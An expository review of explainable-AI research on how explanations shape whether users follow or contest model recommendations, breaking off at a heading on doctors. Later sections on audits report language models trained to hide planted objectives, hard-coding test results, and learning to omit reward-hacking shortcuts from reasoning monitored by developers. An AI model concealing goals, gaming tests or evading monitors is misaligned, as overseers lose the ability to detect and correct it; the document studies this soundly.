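# How explanations affect whether users follow or contest model recommendations

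## What explanations are for, and how their effect on users is measured

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that tries to show people why a model produced a particular output. It matters most where a model recommends and a person decides, such as when a loan officer sees a credit score, a doctor sees a suggested diagnosis, or a caseworker sees a risk rating for a family. An explanation is any information presented with the output as the reasons for it. The usual hope is that explanations will help people accept sound recommendations and challenge faulty ones. Whether they do has to be tested, and the result depends partly on what researchers choose to measure.

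### One loan refusal, explained in four ways

Suppose a woman asks her bank for a loan. The bank's model puts her chance of default at 65%, and the bank refuses anyone above 50%. Two things about her application are unusual: she already pays €900 a month on other debts, and she started her job four months ago. If both were ordinary, the model's estimate would be 20%. With only the high debt it would be 45%, and with only the new job 30%. (The figures are invented.)

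A *feature attribution* lists which inputs pushed the output up or down, and by how much. Here it has to divide the rise from 20% to 65%, which is 45 percentage points, between the debt and the job. The debt adds 25 points to an otherwise ordinary application (20 to 45), but 35 points to one that already includes the new job (30 to 65). Shapley values, a method from game theory, average each input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added, which gives the debt 30 points and the job 15. This is easy with two inputs, but the number of combinations doubles with each further input, so real systems approximate. A *heatmap* is a feature attribution for images and colours the regions that most affected the output.

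A *counterfactual explanation* states the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the output. For example, a rejected loan applicant who pays €900 a month on her debts might be told that she would have got the loan if her payments had been €600. To find this explanation, a program searches all the applications that the model would have approved for the one nearest to hers. But having fourteen months in her job instead of four might also have changed the decision, and whether ten more months is a smaller change than €300 less in monthly payments depends on how the designer measures distance.

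The bank could also show the case of an earlier applicant who had nearly the same debts and work history and stopped repaying the loan in the second year. Researchers call this an example-based explanation. The reader has to work out which of the shared features mattered.

Last, a *written rationale*, now usually written by a language model, gives reasons in ordinary sentences, for instance that her debts are high for her income and she has not been in her job long. It is the easiest of the four to read but the least closely tied to the calculation, since a language model can write a fluent sentence about debt whether or not debt affected the recommendation. Experimenters sometimes use a *placebo explanation* as a control, such as "we declined the application because it did not meet our criteria", which looks like a reason but contains no information about her case.

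### Who wants explanations, and for what

There was little evidence about what organisations did with these methods until *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) reported interviews with roughly fifty people in about thirty organisations. About twenty interviewees were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explanations, and the interviewers asked what they would want them for. The other thirty or so described what they had already built. They came from about twenty organisations, most of them members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil-society groups.

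The first group named four purposes. One was debugging, which meant finding out why a model does badly on certain inputs or which of its sixty features it could do without. Another was monitoring. The data a model receives after launch drift away from its training data, and teams wanted to know which drifting inputs were affecting the results. The third was transparency, which meant giving customers reasons for an underwriting decision, answering complaints, satisfying regulators and generally giving outsiders grounds for confidence. The fourth was audit. Financial firms must review their models internally, and reviewers change an input slightly to see whether the output jumps.

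These purposes matter to different people. Engineers want to know whether the features that drive the model make sense. Executives want to honour the company's published AI principles, though some interviewees thought explanations had become a formality. Front-line decision-makers, such as loan officers and content moderators, need explanations they can use on the case in front of them. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) describes a follow-up workshop with 33 developers, designers, lawyers and policymakers. A participant from healthcare said that clinicians must know how a model fails before they feel able to veto it, and another participant warned that officials who cannot override a model in an individual case grow sceptical of it. Regulators want evidence that a firm can account for its decisions. The people affected want to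 know which facts about them counted, so that they can object to any that shouldn't have. In some places, they have a legal right to part of this.

Bhatt and colleagues found that most deployed explanations served the engineers who had built the model. Of the eight deployments they tabulate, five were for engineers, and the other three were for loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators. None was for applicants or customers. Interviewees gave several reasons for this. Explanations often clashed with what experts knew about the subject, some took too long to compute while a customer waited, and some risked leaking information about the model or the people in its training data. One insurer had hoped to show drivers the past drivers most like them, but its method kept returning outliers.

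This evidence comes from interviews at organisations that mostly belonged to one network, and it is now more than six years old. The nearest thing to an update is a survey by Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, which asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Twenty named enhancing trust as a goal, twenty named understanding patterns in data, eighteen named debugging, and only three mentioned compliance with regulations. Feature attribution was still the most popular family of methods, with 24 respondents using sixteen different techniques. Fifteen respondents had trouble explaining results to end users, and fifteen did not know how to check whether an explanation was any good. Four had run a user study. The sample is small, and people who found explanations useless had less reason to answer, but explanation tools still seem to work better inside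 the organisation than outside it.

*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) sorted 82 studies by how they used explanations. Fifty used them to support decisions, and one used them to audit a model. So most of what researchers know about users in medicine concerns clinicians or patients making decisions, and little of it concerns engineers, who were long the main users of explanations.

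### Why the purposes conflict

When a model is wrong, no explanation can serve both to build confidence and to support an audit. The first purpose requires readers to accept the recommendation, while the second requires the explanation to expose a fault, which should make them trust the model less.

The 2020 interviews contain an example of each. One company built software that recognises drivers' facial expressions. Its detector for raised cheeks turned out to rely on the mouth, because people who raise their cheeks are usually smiling. A heatmap that highlights the mouth is valuable to an engineer because it looks wrong. Other organisations treated domain experts' judgement as the standard an explanation had to meet, and tried to bring explanations closer to it. A firm that explains credit models preferred Shapley values to LIME, a method that fits a simple model around the single case,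 because LIME's results clashed with human intuition. LIME's output also varies with the random sample it draws, so the firm may well have chosen correctly. Still, anyone who always picks the explanation that experts find natural will also reject accurate explanations of a model that is doing something strange.

Many projects use explanations for both trust and debugging. In the 2026 survey, 20 of 34 respondents ticked trust and 18 ticked debugging, so at least four ticked both for the same project. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out that people also explain themselves for several reasons, including to let a listener check their thinking and to win the listener over. It argues that persuasiveness is an incentive of whoever gives the explanation, and that pursuing it is an ethical problem for AI designers.

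Someone who thinks explanations should build confidence can answer that only deserved confidence counts. That seems right, but then researchers can't treat acceptance as the sign of success. They have to look separately at what users do when the model is right and when it is wrong.

### Following, overriding and the trouble with averages

Users *follow* a recommendation when they adopt it as their own decision. They *override* it when they decide otherwise, which requires authority over the decision. *Contesting* a recommendation includes overriding it, as well as requests for review or appeal by people it affects. *Overreliance* means following a wrong recommendation, and *underreliance* means rejecting a correct one. *Appropriate reliance* means following correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones.

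The two simplest statistics are how often people agree with the AI and how often their final decisions are correct. Both can improve while people get worse at catching errors. Take 100 cases with two possible answers each, and an AI that is right in 80 of them (again with invented numbers):

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations that users follow (of 80) | 70 | 76 |
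| Right recommendations that users reject: underreliance | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong recommendations that users follow: overreliance (of 20) | 12 | 17 |
| Wrong recommendations that users reject: errors caught | 8 | 3 |
| Agreement with the AI (of 100) | 82 | 93 |
| Correct final decisions (of 100) | 78 | 79 |

Agreement rises by eleven cases and accuracy by one, which could pass for a modest success if only those two rows were published. But the number of errors caught drops from eight to three. Users gained six correct decisions because they rejected good advice less often, and lost five because they accepted bad advice more often. The accuracy total shows only the difference. If wrongly approving a loan costs the bank much more than wrongly refusing one, or much less, the bank may be worse off overall.

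When an AI is right more than half the time, users can become more accurate just by agreeing with it more often. If it is right four times in five, accuracy improves as long as the follow rate for right advice rises by more than a quarter as much as the follow rate for wrong advice. In the table, explanations raise the follow rate for right advice by 7.5 percentage points (from 87.5% to 95%) and for wrong advice by 25 (from 60% to 85%), so accuracy improves slightly. The gap between the two rates is a better measure of judgement. It falls from 27.5 points without explanations to 10 with them, so these users have become much worse at telling good advice from bad.

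More agreement also lowers the highest accuracy users can reach. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) explains that if an AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time, their joint accuracy could be anywhere from a third to 100%, depending on which recommendations they override. The users in the table who override 18 recommendations could make at most 98 correct decisions, while those who override seven could make at most 87.

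A person who followed every recommendation in the table without reading it would get 80 right, more than either group, which complicates the concern about overreliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) points out that researchers label recommendations right or wrong afterwards, while users can only estimate how likely the AI is to be right and choose accordingly. Somebody who knows only the AI's track record should follow it every time, and will then overrely on all 20 errors without having reasoned badly. The framework therefore separates how often people follow recommendations from how well they use the information in each case. The drop from 8 to 3 may be no loss for a user with no independent knowledge, but it defeats most of the purpose of employing someone to check the model.

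In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria, all with some experience of buying or assessing used cars, to judge whether asking prices were reasonable or too high. Each participant saw sixteen listings with advice from GPT-5.1. The researchers had chosen the pool of listings so that the advice was right for exactly 75% of them, as judged by three independent car experts. Some participants saw only the recommendation, and others also saw a written rationale. Per 100 decisions, the rationale raised the number of right recommendations that people followed from 50.8 to 53.9, and the number of wrong ones from 14.1 to 15.0. The number of wrong recommendations they rejected fell from 10.9 to 10.0, while accuracy rose from 61.8% to 63.9%.

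That is much milder than in the invented table. The gap between the two follow rates barely changes, from about 11 points without the rationale to 12 with it. Two further groups also saw separate verdicts from the photographs and from the specifications. When Mishra and colleagues pooled all four groups, explanations clearly raised the following of right advice (69.9% to 74.6%), while the small fall in errors caught could easily have been chance. So people followed the AI more often without getting better at telling right advice from wrong. Both groups also did worse than the AI alone. Mishra and colleagues report this result as support for their hypothesis that explanations increase "appropriate reliance", because their main measure of appropriate reliance is the accuracy of the final decision. They warn against reading the gain as better discrimination, but a reader who stopped at the hypothesis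 test would be misled.

### What the user would have decided alone

The four-way split doesn't show whether the advice changed the user's decision. A loan officer who agrees with a right recommendation may have been persuaded by it, or she may have already thought the same. To tell these apart, many experimenters now ask for a decision before showing the advice, then let people revise it. This design yields two ratios. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switched to the right answer when they had started out wrong and the AI was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often people kept their answer when they had started out right and the AI was wrong.

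Measuring both how often users accept right advice and how often they keep their own right answers can reveal a trade-off that a single score would hide. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with similar examples accepted right advice more often than people who saw feature attributions, by somewhere between 0.3% and 32.9%. But they kept their own right answers less often than people who saw no explanation, by somewhere between 1.0% and 24.6%. Both ranges are wide and nearly reach zero, so the direction of each effect is more believable than its size.

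*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance in some form, and found little agreement on how to measure it. Sixteen reported accuracy, thirteen overreliance, ten relative AI reliance and only eight underreliance. The review excluded experiments that measured only agreement or accuracy, so practice in the wider field must be less rigorous. Twenty of the 22 had people decide before they saw the advice. In many workplaces, however, the recommendation is on the screen from the start, and making people commit to an answer first is itself a known way to reduce overreliance. Laboratory results may therefore overstate how well an explanation would work in an office.

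### Stated trust and actual behaviour

Many studies also ask people how much they trust the system, or how helpful they found the explanation. These questions measure attitudes, which can differ from behaviour. Someone may trust a tool but reject its recommendation, and a caseworker may follow a tool she distrusts because her manager expects her to. Raees and Papangelis add that people can report high trust in a system merely because it tends to agree with them.

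Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, measured both how helpful people found explanations and whether they used the AI's verdicts. They gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on factual claims, half of them wrong, and let everyone open the documents behind each verdict. One group got a rationale for the verdict, another got an account of why the AI was more or less certain, and the control group got text that only restated the verdict and the certainty score. Participants rated the two real explanations as more helpful, at 3.9 and 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for the control text. These ratings alone would have made the explanations look successful, but the three groups used the AI's verdict at statistically indistinguishable rates, between 52% and 58% of the time, and did not differ in trust.

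This experiment can't settle how well trust predicts behaviour for a given person. Warren and colleagues report a moderate positive correlation between trust and use of the AI's verdicts across all participants (0.43), but a negative one within each of the three groups. Pooling groups that differ in neither trust nor use should not reverse the correlation, so a sign is probably wrong somewhere. The behavioural measure is also limited because people chose between using the verdict and doing more research, so declining the AI's answer was not the same as overriding it.

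### Faithful explanations and persuasive ones

Everything so far concerns an explanation's effect on the reader, which is separate from whether the explanation is true of the model. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation accurately describes what produced the output. *Persuasiveness*, which many papers call plausibility, is how convincing people find the explanation. A third property, verifiability, is the degree to which an explanation lets the user check the recommendation with less effort than doing the task alone. If the bank's model had used the woman's postcode to reach its decision, a letter about her debts would be persuasive but unfaithful. She might spend a year paying down the debts and then be refused again, or appeal on a ground that had played no part in the decision.

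Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing the two is dangerous, for example when a judge sees a prediction of reoffending and takes the attached explanation for the model's real reasoning. They also show why good results with users can't establish faithfulness. In their example, a system highlights words in a text as the supposed basis for its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve. The highlights would still misrepresent how the system works, so faithfulness has to be tested on the model itself.

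The oldest such test is to delete the inputs identified as important in the explanation and check whether the output changes. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether reading a rationale helps someone guess what the model will do on a slightly different case, as it should if the rationale is faithful. They tested 18 language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases about topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Five models, some of them among the 18, did the guessing. The score is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy achieved with the rationale. If the guessers are right 70% of the time without it and 79% with it, they have gained 9 of a possible 30 points, so the score is 30%.

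Every model's rationales helped the guessers, with scores between 11% and 37%. This is decent evidence that written rationales carry information about the models that produce them, but also that they leave most of the guessers' mistakes uncorrected. In 5 to 15% of cases, the rationale led all five guessers to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on and cited a principle of not taking active measures, which would have seemed sensible to someone who read only that answer. But it swerved when the sexes were swapped so that driving on would kill the women.

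Refusals can be checked more directly. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had small open models choose among candidates with short profiles and name what was missing from one they had ruled out, such as a date of death. Rastogi then added a sentence with the missing fact and asked again. In one run with three models, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length, with odds about 3.6 times as high. Three other models showed no clear effect. The firmest result came from a run with more candidates, where the same irrelevant sentence changed the choice more when added to the profile the model had described as incomplete than to one it had never mentioned. Some of the apparent response to the missing fact may therefore be a response to any edit to that profile. A bank could check its own refusals the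 same way, by correcting the fact named in the refusal letter and seeing whether the model's answer changes.

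## Engineers and auditors searching a model for faults

A loan officer who overrides a credit score affects one application, while an engineer who decides that the credit model is faulty can retrain, restrict or withdraw it, which affects everyone who applies later. Debugging, monitoring and auditing, three of the purposes for explanations that Bhatt and colleagues heard about in their interviews, all lead to such decisions. An explanation is useful to an engineer if it leads her to reject faulty models and still accept sound ones.

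### The husky and the wolf

The best-known demonstration comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME. To explain why a classifier labelled a photo as a wolf, LIME divides the photo into patches of similar neighbouring pixels and makes thousands of copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out. It runs the classifier on every copy. Then it gives each patch a weight, chosen so that adding up the weights of the visible patches comes as close as possible to the classifier's output. Formally, it looks for the weighted sum g that minimises

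Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

where z runs over the copies, f(z) is the classifier's output for a copy, and π(z) is a number that shrinks as the copy gets less like the original photo. Near-copies therefore count most, and the result describes the classifier only in the neighbourhood of this one photo.

As an invented example, suppose a photo has two patches, the animal and the snow behind it. The classifier's wolf probability is 90% for the whole photo, 85% with the animal greyed out, 20% with the snow greyed out and 15% with both greyed out. These figures fit a sum of 15%, plus 70 points if the snow is visible and 5 points if the animal is. A heatmap of these weights would highlight the snow. Real photos have many more patches, and a sum fits them less exactly, so LIME keeps only a few patches, which also makes the result easier to read.

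Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on twenty photos in which every wolf was on snow and no husky was. On sixty new photos, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, and the other two mislabelled a husky on snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it distinguished wolves from huskies. They then saw the same ten photos with LIME's explanations and answered again. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

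These are big changes for such a small group, but the study's design limits what they show. Everyone saw a faulty classifier, so the explanations might also have reduced their trust in a sound one. No comparison group looked at the photos twice without explanations, and asking people the same question again is itself a hint. Seventeen of the 27 had also distrusted the classifier from the start, and twelve had already thought of snow, so for them the explanation confirmed a suspicion. At least thirteen others did learn something, but snow is about as easy a fault to recognise as one could design, because it has a name, fills a visible part of the photo and is obviously not part of a wolf.

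A less famous experiment in the same paper is better evidence that explanations can help people find a fault they don't suspect. Two classifiers sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism. The first scored 94.0% on held-out posts from the same collection and the second 88.6%, but on web pages gathered separately they scored 57.3% and 69.0%. The first had learned from words in the message headers, such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training posts, 99% of them in the atheism group. Ribeiro and colleagues recruited people without machine-learning expertise on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Nobody warned the recruits about the headers, and they only had to notice that words like "Posting" have nothing to do with atheism. Some saw six posts with the words that most influenced each classifier highlighted, and most of them picked the classifier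 that did better on the web pages, despite its lower score on the held-out posts. Others deleted words that seemed irrelevant to religion, and after three rounds of about four minutes each, the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages.

### Explanations that people misread or get lost in

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, found that data scientists misread the output of standard explanation tools and trusted it too much. This is a serious problem if the tools are supposed to catch those same data scientists' errors. Better teaching may prevent some of these mistakes. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) describes interviews with ten practitioners who used a different tool. Most used it successfully to answer questions about a model, though they struggled with background concepts such as prior class probabilities (how common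 each answer is before looking at the case). The paper recommends good tutorials even for experienced users.

People can understand a model quite well and still miss its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the sale prices of New York apartments with help from a simple pricing formula. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, some participants could see the formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Another group got no predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the predictions were almost identical across the groups that got them.

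People who could see the two-fact formula understood it well enough to guess the model's predictions better than the other participants could. But they followed its ordinary predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact model as a black box. The last apartment was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and ignored the number of bedrooms, so its price was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't, although the cause of the error was on their screens. A second experiment found the same result with 750 new people and prices scaled down to ordinary American levels. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, neither experiment found a clear difference in how far people departed from the model's price.

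The likeliest reason is that the formula drew attention away from the apartment. In the fourth experiment, the disadvantage of seeing the formula nearly disappeared when a note also pointed out that the apartment was unusual. In the third, participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, and those shown the formula corrected the errors better than in the earlier experiments. The participants were laypeople pricing one apartment at a time, and they were not asked to judge the model. An engineer reviewing the formula on its own might well object to $350,000 per bathroom, but one who reviews it by clicking through hundreds of cases is in much the same position as the participants.

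### False cues that nobody has mentioned

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ask whether explanations would help an engineer who inherits a model and doesn't know that it relies on a false cue. In their example, the model detects arthritis in knee X-rays but relies on a tag that one hospital prints on its images. They trained models on X-rays of hands and knees and on photos of dogs, and planted a false cue in the images of one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to other images switched its answer to that class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

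When the cue was a visible tag and the image contained it, the faulty models' heatmaps highlighted it. Adebayo and colleagues scored how closely each heatmap resembled an ideal one that marked only the tag. Identical images score 1, and two random images typically score well below 0.1. For hand X-rays, four heatmap methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81. But sound models' heatmaps often highlighted the tag too. For dog photos, the faulty models' heatmaps scored 0.71 to 0.88 and the sound models' 0.73 to 0.81, so an engineer who saw a highlighted tag would have learned very little about whether the model used it.

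No heatmap method reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone looking for it. Ribeiro and colleagues had anticipated a version of this problem. A classifier that labels sepia photos "retro" can't be explained by which patches are present, because the tint covers the whole image.

If the engineer doesn't suspect the tag, she may only look at X-rays without one. Adebayo and colleagues therefore compared the heatmaps that faulty and sound models produced for ordinary images, and concluded that the differences would not reliably alert her. This part of their case is weaker because the heatmaps did differ. On hand X-rays, three of the four methods gave similarities of 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by their own rule of thumb. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations of faulty and sound models, and argues that some methods may detect unknown cues. But an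 engineer usually has only one model and no copy known to be sound for comparison, and two sound models might also produce different heatmaps.

The more direct evidence is an experiment in which 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some had heard in advance that the model might rely on false cues. The explanations were heatmaps, lists of the training images that had most influenced the prediction, or concept scores, which measure how much a class depends on a concept that the user has defined with examples. The median ratings were:

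| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rated the faulty model below the midpoint, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked without a warning. But even without one, people who saw heatmaps or concept scores gave the faulty model a median rating one point lower than the sound one, while people without explanations gave both the same median rating. A rating of three means undecided, and an undecided engineer might at least look again. However, the one clear success came from concept scores, which can only test a cue somebody has thought of.

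### Language models with planted secrets

In a language model, the fault may be a goal or a habit, and a capable model might conceal it when asked about it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) staged an audit to test whether people could find such a fault. One team trained a language model to exploit known biases in the program that scored its answers, and then trained it not to reveal this objective. Teams who didn't know the objective examined the model with behavioural tests, tools that read its internal computations, and searches of its training data. Three of the four teams found it, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that success depended heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed. With only one failure, we can't tell whether that team lacked skill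 or just lacked the data. But if the other teams succeeded mainly because they had the data, the audit is weaker evidence for explanations than their success rate suggests, because searching training data is different from reading why a model gave an answer.

Human audits are expensive, and a team that has learned the hidden behaviour can't repeat the test. Sheshadri and colleagues instead used an AI auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of fourteen hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They then trained each version not to disclose its behaviour. The auditor questioned each version and submitted ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if another model judged any guess correct. The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation, and in 58.0%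 with the best tool, which had a helper model write many openings for the target to continue as plain text.

Tools that read or altered the target's internal activity did worse than this. On the versions that were easiest to audit, success averaged 46.9% with five such tools, compared with 40.2% for conversation alone. On versions trained harder not to confess, the auditor did slightly worse with these tools than with no extra tool. One of them, which pushes a model towards honesty, lowered overall success to 22.3%, because the targets confessed to faults they didn't have and the auditor investigated them.

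Sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into separate features and label each one, helped the auditor detect one version's hidden hostility to AI regulation in eight runs out of sixteen, up from one. With two of the text-based tools, it detected the hostility in fifteen. Another version cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. For this version, the autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of competition problems, which were close to the answer. But the auditor didn't recognise the clue, as with the $350,000 bathrooms, and kept asking generic questions about code and puzzles.

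An auditing tool can also get credit for revealing something the auditor could have learned by asking the model. To control for this, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule. A third of the models gave truthful reasons when prompted, a third had no training in giving reasons, and a third confidently cited facts that played no part in the rule. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with a tool's output, and predicted others. When the models gave truthful reasons, asking for them worked at least as well as any tool for examining their internals. When the reasons were missing or false, gradient-based feature attributions (estimates of how the output would shift if an input changed slightly) improved accuracy by three to five percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and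 several other internal methods gave no reliable benefit.

That advantage is real but small, and it comes in the situation where an auditor most needs one. Most successful audits seem to depend on what the model can be led to put into words. *How to train your model organism* (2026) covers 163 models with planted biases. Audits without internal access succeeded more often on the models that verbalised their bias more readily, with a correlation of 0.79.

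### Behaviour that nobody planted

Planting a fault may also make it artificially easy to find. Narrow retraining tends to leave traces, such as concepts active inside the model that appear nowhere in the conversation, so an auditor can look for whatever doesn't belong. To study faults that had arisen naturally, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. They had an AI investigator pick out odd behaviour and edit the prompts to find its cause.

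In one case, the open model Gemma 3 27B explained a short function that returns random numbers. In 26 of 30 attempts, it gave the range as 2 to 9, when the true range was 2 to 11. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min". When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error once in 30 attempts, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

Karvonen and colleagues then gave another AI, Claude Opus 4.8, a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. It predicted this with or without one of three tools that read a model's internal activity, all of which had helped in earlier audits of planted faults. None of the tools improved its predictions for either of the two target models. Predictors from OpenAI and Google did no better with the tools, and a night of automated tuning didn't help. The tool outputs usually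 described both the thing being edited and the odd behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. One tool's outputs explicitly linked the two as cause and effect in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour.

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can edit the prompt can see the result directly and doesn't need to predict it. They see the test as practice for questions that an edit can't settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested. Auditors have little reason to trust a tool on such questions if it fails on ones whose answers they can check.

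### Monitoring a model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this text, usually with the help of another model, to monitor what their systems are doing. The reasoning can help produce the answer because the model uses it as input, unlike a rationale written after the decision. If a model writes that it will make a test pass without fixing the program, a monitor can stop it or send the case to a person, but reasoning that mentions no such plan is harder to interpret.

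Researchers usually test whether a model's reasoning is faithful by adding a hint to a question, such as that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model answers B only when given the hint, the hint influenced its answer, and faithful reasoning should mention it. But this test is narrow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method that improved results by 35 percentage points on hint tests and by 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. In their own investigations of reasoning models, they found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even from the visible reasoning, including some where the reasoning was unfaithful.

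Training can also teach a model to leave things out of its reasoning. Developers often penalise a model for taking shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task. If the penalty depends on what the reasoning says, the model can avoid it by giving up the shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. Google accidentally applied such a penalty, and Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the episode to illustrate why the company does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during the training run, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without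 mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A monitor that counted suspicious words would have recorded a large improvement while the model's behaviour got worse. Google could tell that the behaviour had worsened because it also had evidence from the solutions. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. The finding comes from one small run that didn't feed into any released model, and the exact figures may not carry over to other models. At the end of the run, the reasoning still mentioned nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts, so reading it would have caught many of them, but reasoning that mentioned none had become much weaker evidence that nothing was wrong.

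Models may perform worse when they leave steps out of their written reasoning. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) summarises Google's tests as showing that the model can often defeat monitoring when it has a reason to, but then does worse on hard tasks. Monitoring should therefore be most reliable on tasks that are too hard to do without writing out the steps. However, developers don't always know how much control a model has over its reasoning. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control than any current model, but nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark that measures it did not exist yet.

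### Unsuspected faults

So far, explanations have been better at confirming suspected faults than at finding unsuspected ones. The main exception is a false cue that the explanation shows directly, such as snow or "Posting", which anyone with common sense can see doesn't belong. People who build tools for reading a model's internal activity often reply that the tools are meant to suggest hypotheses for other methods to test. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases where a tool had done this. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian, and the tool pointed to training examples whose prompts had been translated into English while the replies had not. In all four cases, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Guessing a cause afterwards is easier than discovering it, and a tool could still be useful for picking the right guess from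 a list. But that requires judging which explanation is right, and the three tools failed to help with a similar task in the prediction test.

Their own investigator found unexpected behaviour more simply, by sampling many answers and looking for strange ones. It then ran five to fifteen edits on each, for about one or two dollars in total, before writing the explanation.

Cheap AI auditors also make this sort of search practical for ordinary prediction models, but they produce many false alarms. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) had GPT-6 Astra audit 32 models that predict death or disability after a stroke. It could only submit imaginary patients and see the predictions. Twenty-four of the models had a planted flaw: a group of patients whose risk was set too low, a risk factor that worked backwards, or a sudden jump in risk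 at an arbitrary value. GPT-6 Astra audited each of these models three times. It found the flaw in 69 of the 72 runs and listed it first in 68 of those. A script written by people who knew the three kinds of flaw found all 24. GPT-6 Astra didn't have the script's search procedure or its list of established risk factors, but its instructions described the three kinds of problem to report, so the result doesn't show what it would find without that description.

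GPT-6 Astra also reported 1,089 problems that Liu and Yang could check against the models, and 60% failed the check. Most of those were real irregularities too small to meet the threshold, but 15% of all the checkable reports described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model at all. GPT-6 Astra reported more problems per run on the eight models without a planted flaw than on the flawed ones, an average of 17.3 compared with 10.0. It listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on the models without a planted flaw. The first problem listed passed the check in six of those runs, and in eleven Liu and Yang could not find it in the model.

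## Doctors choosing drugs with an AI recommendation

A doctor choosing a drug has one real patient and one recommendation, whereas an auditor can test a model on imaginary patients until they find a fault. An explanation protects the doctor's patient only if it helps the doctor notice that this particular recommendation is bad. Researchers usually study this with written cases, which let them choose when the advice will be wrong.

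### Antidepressants for five invented patients

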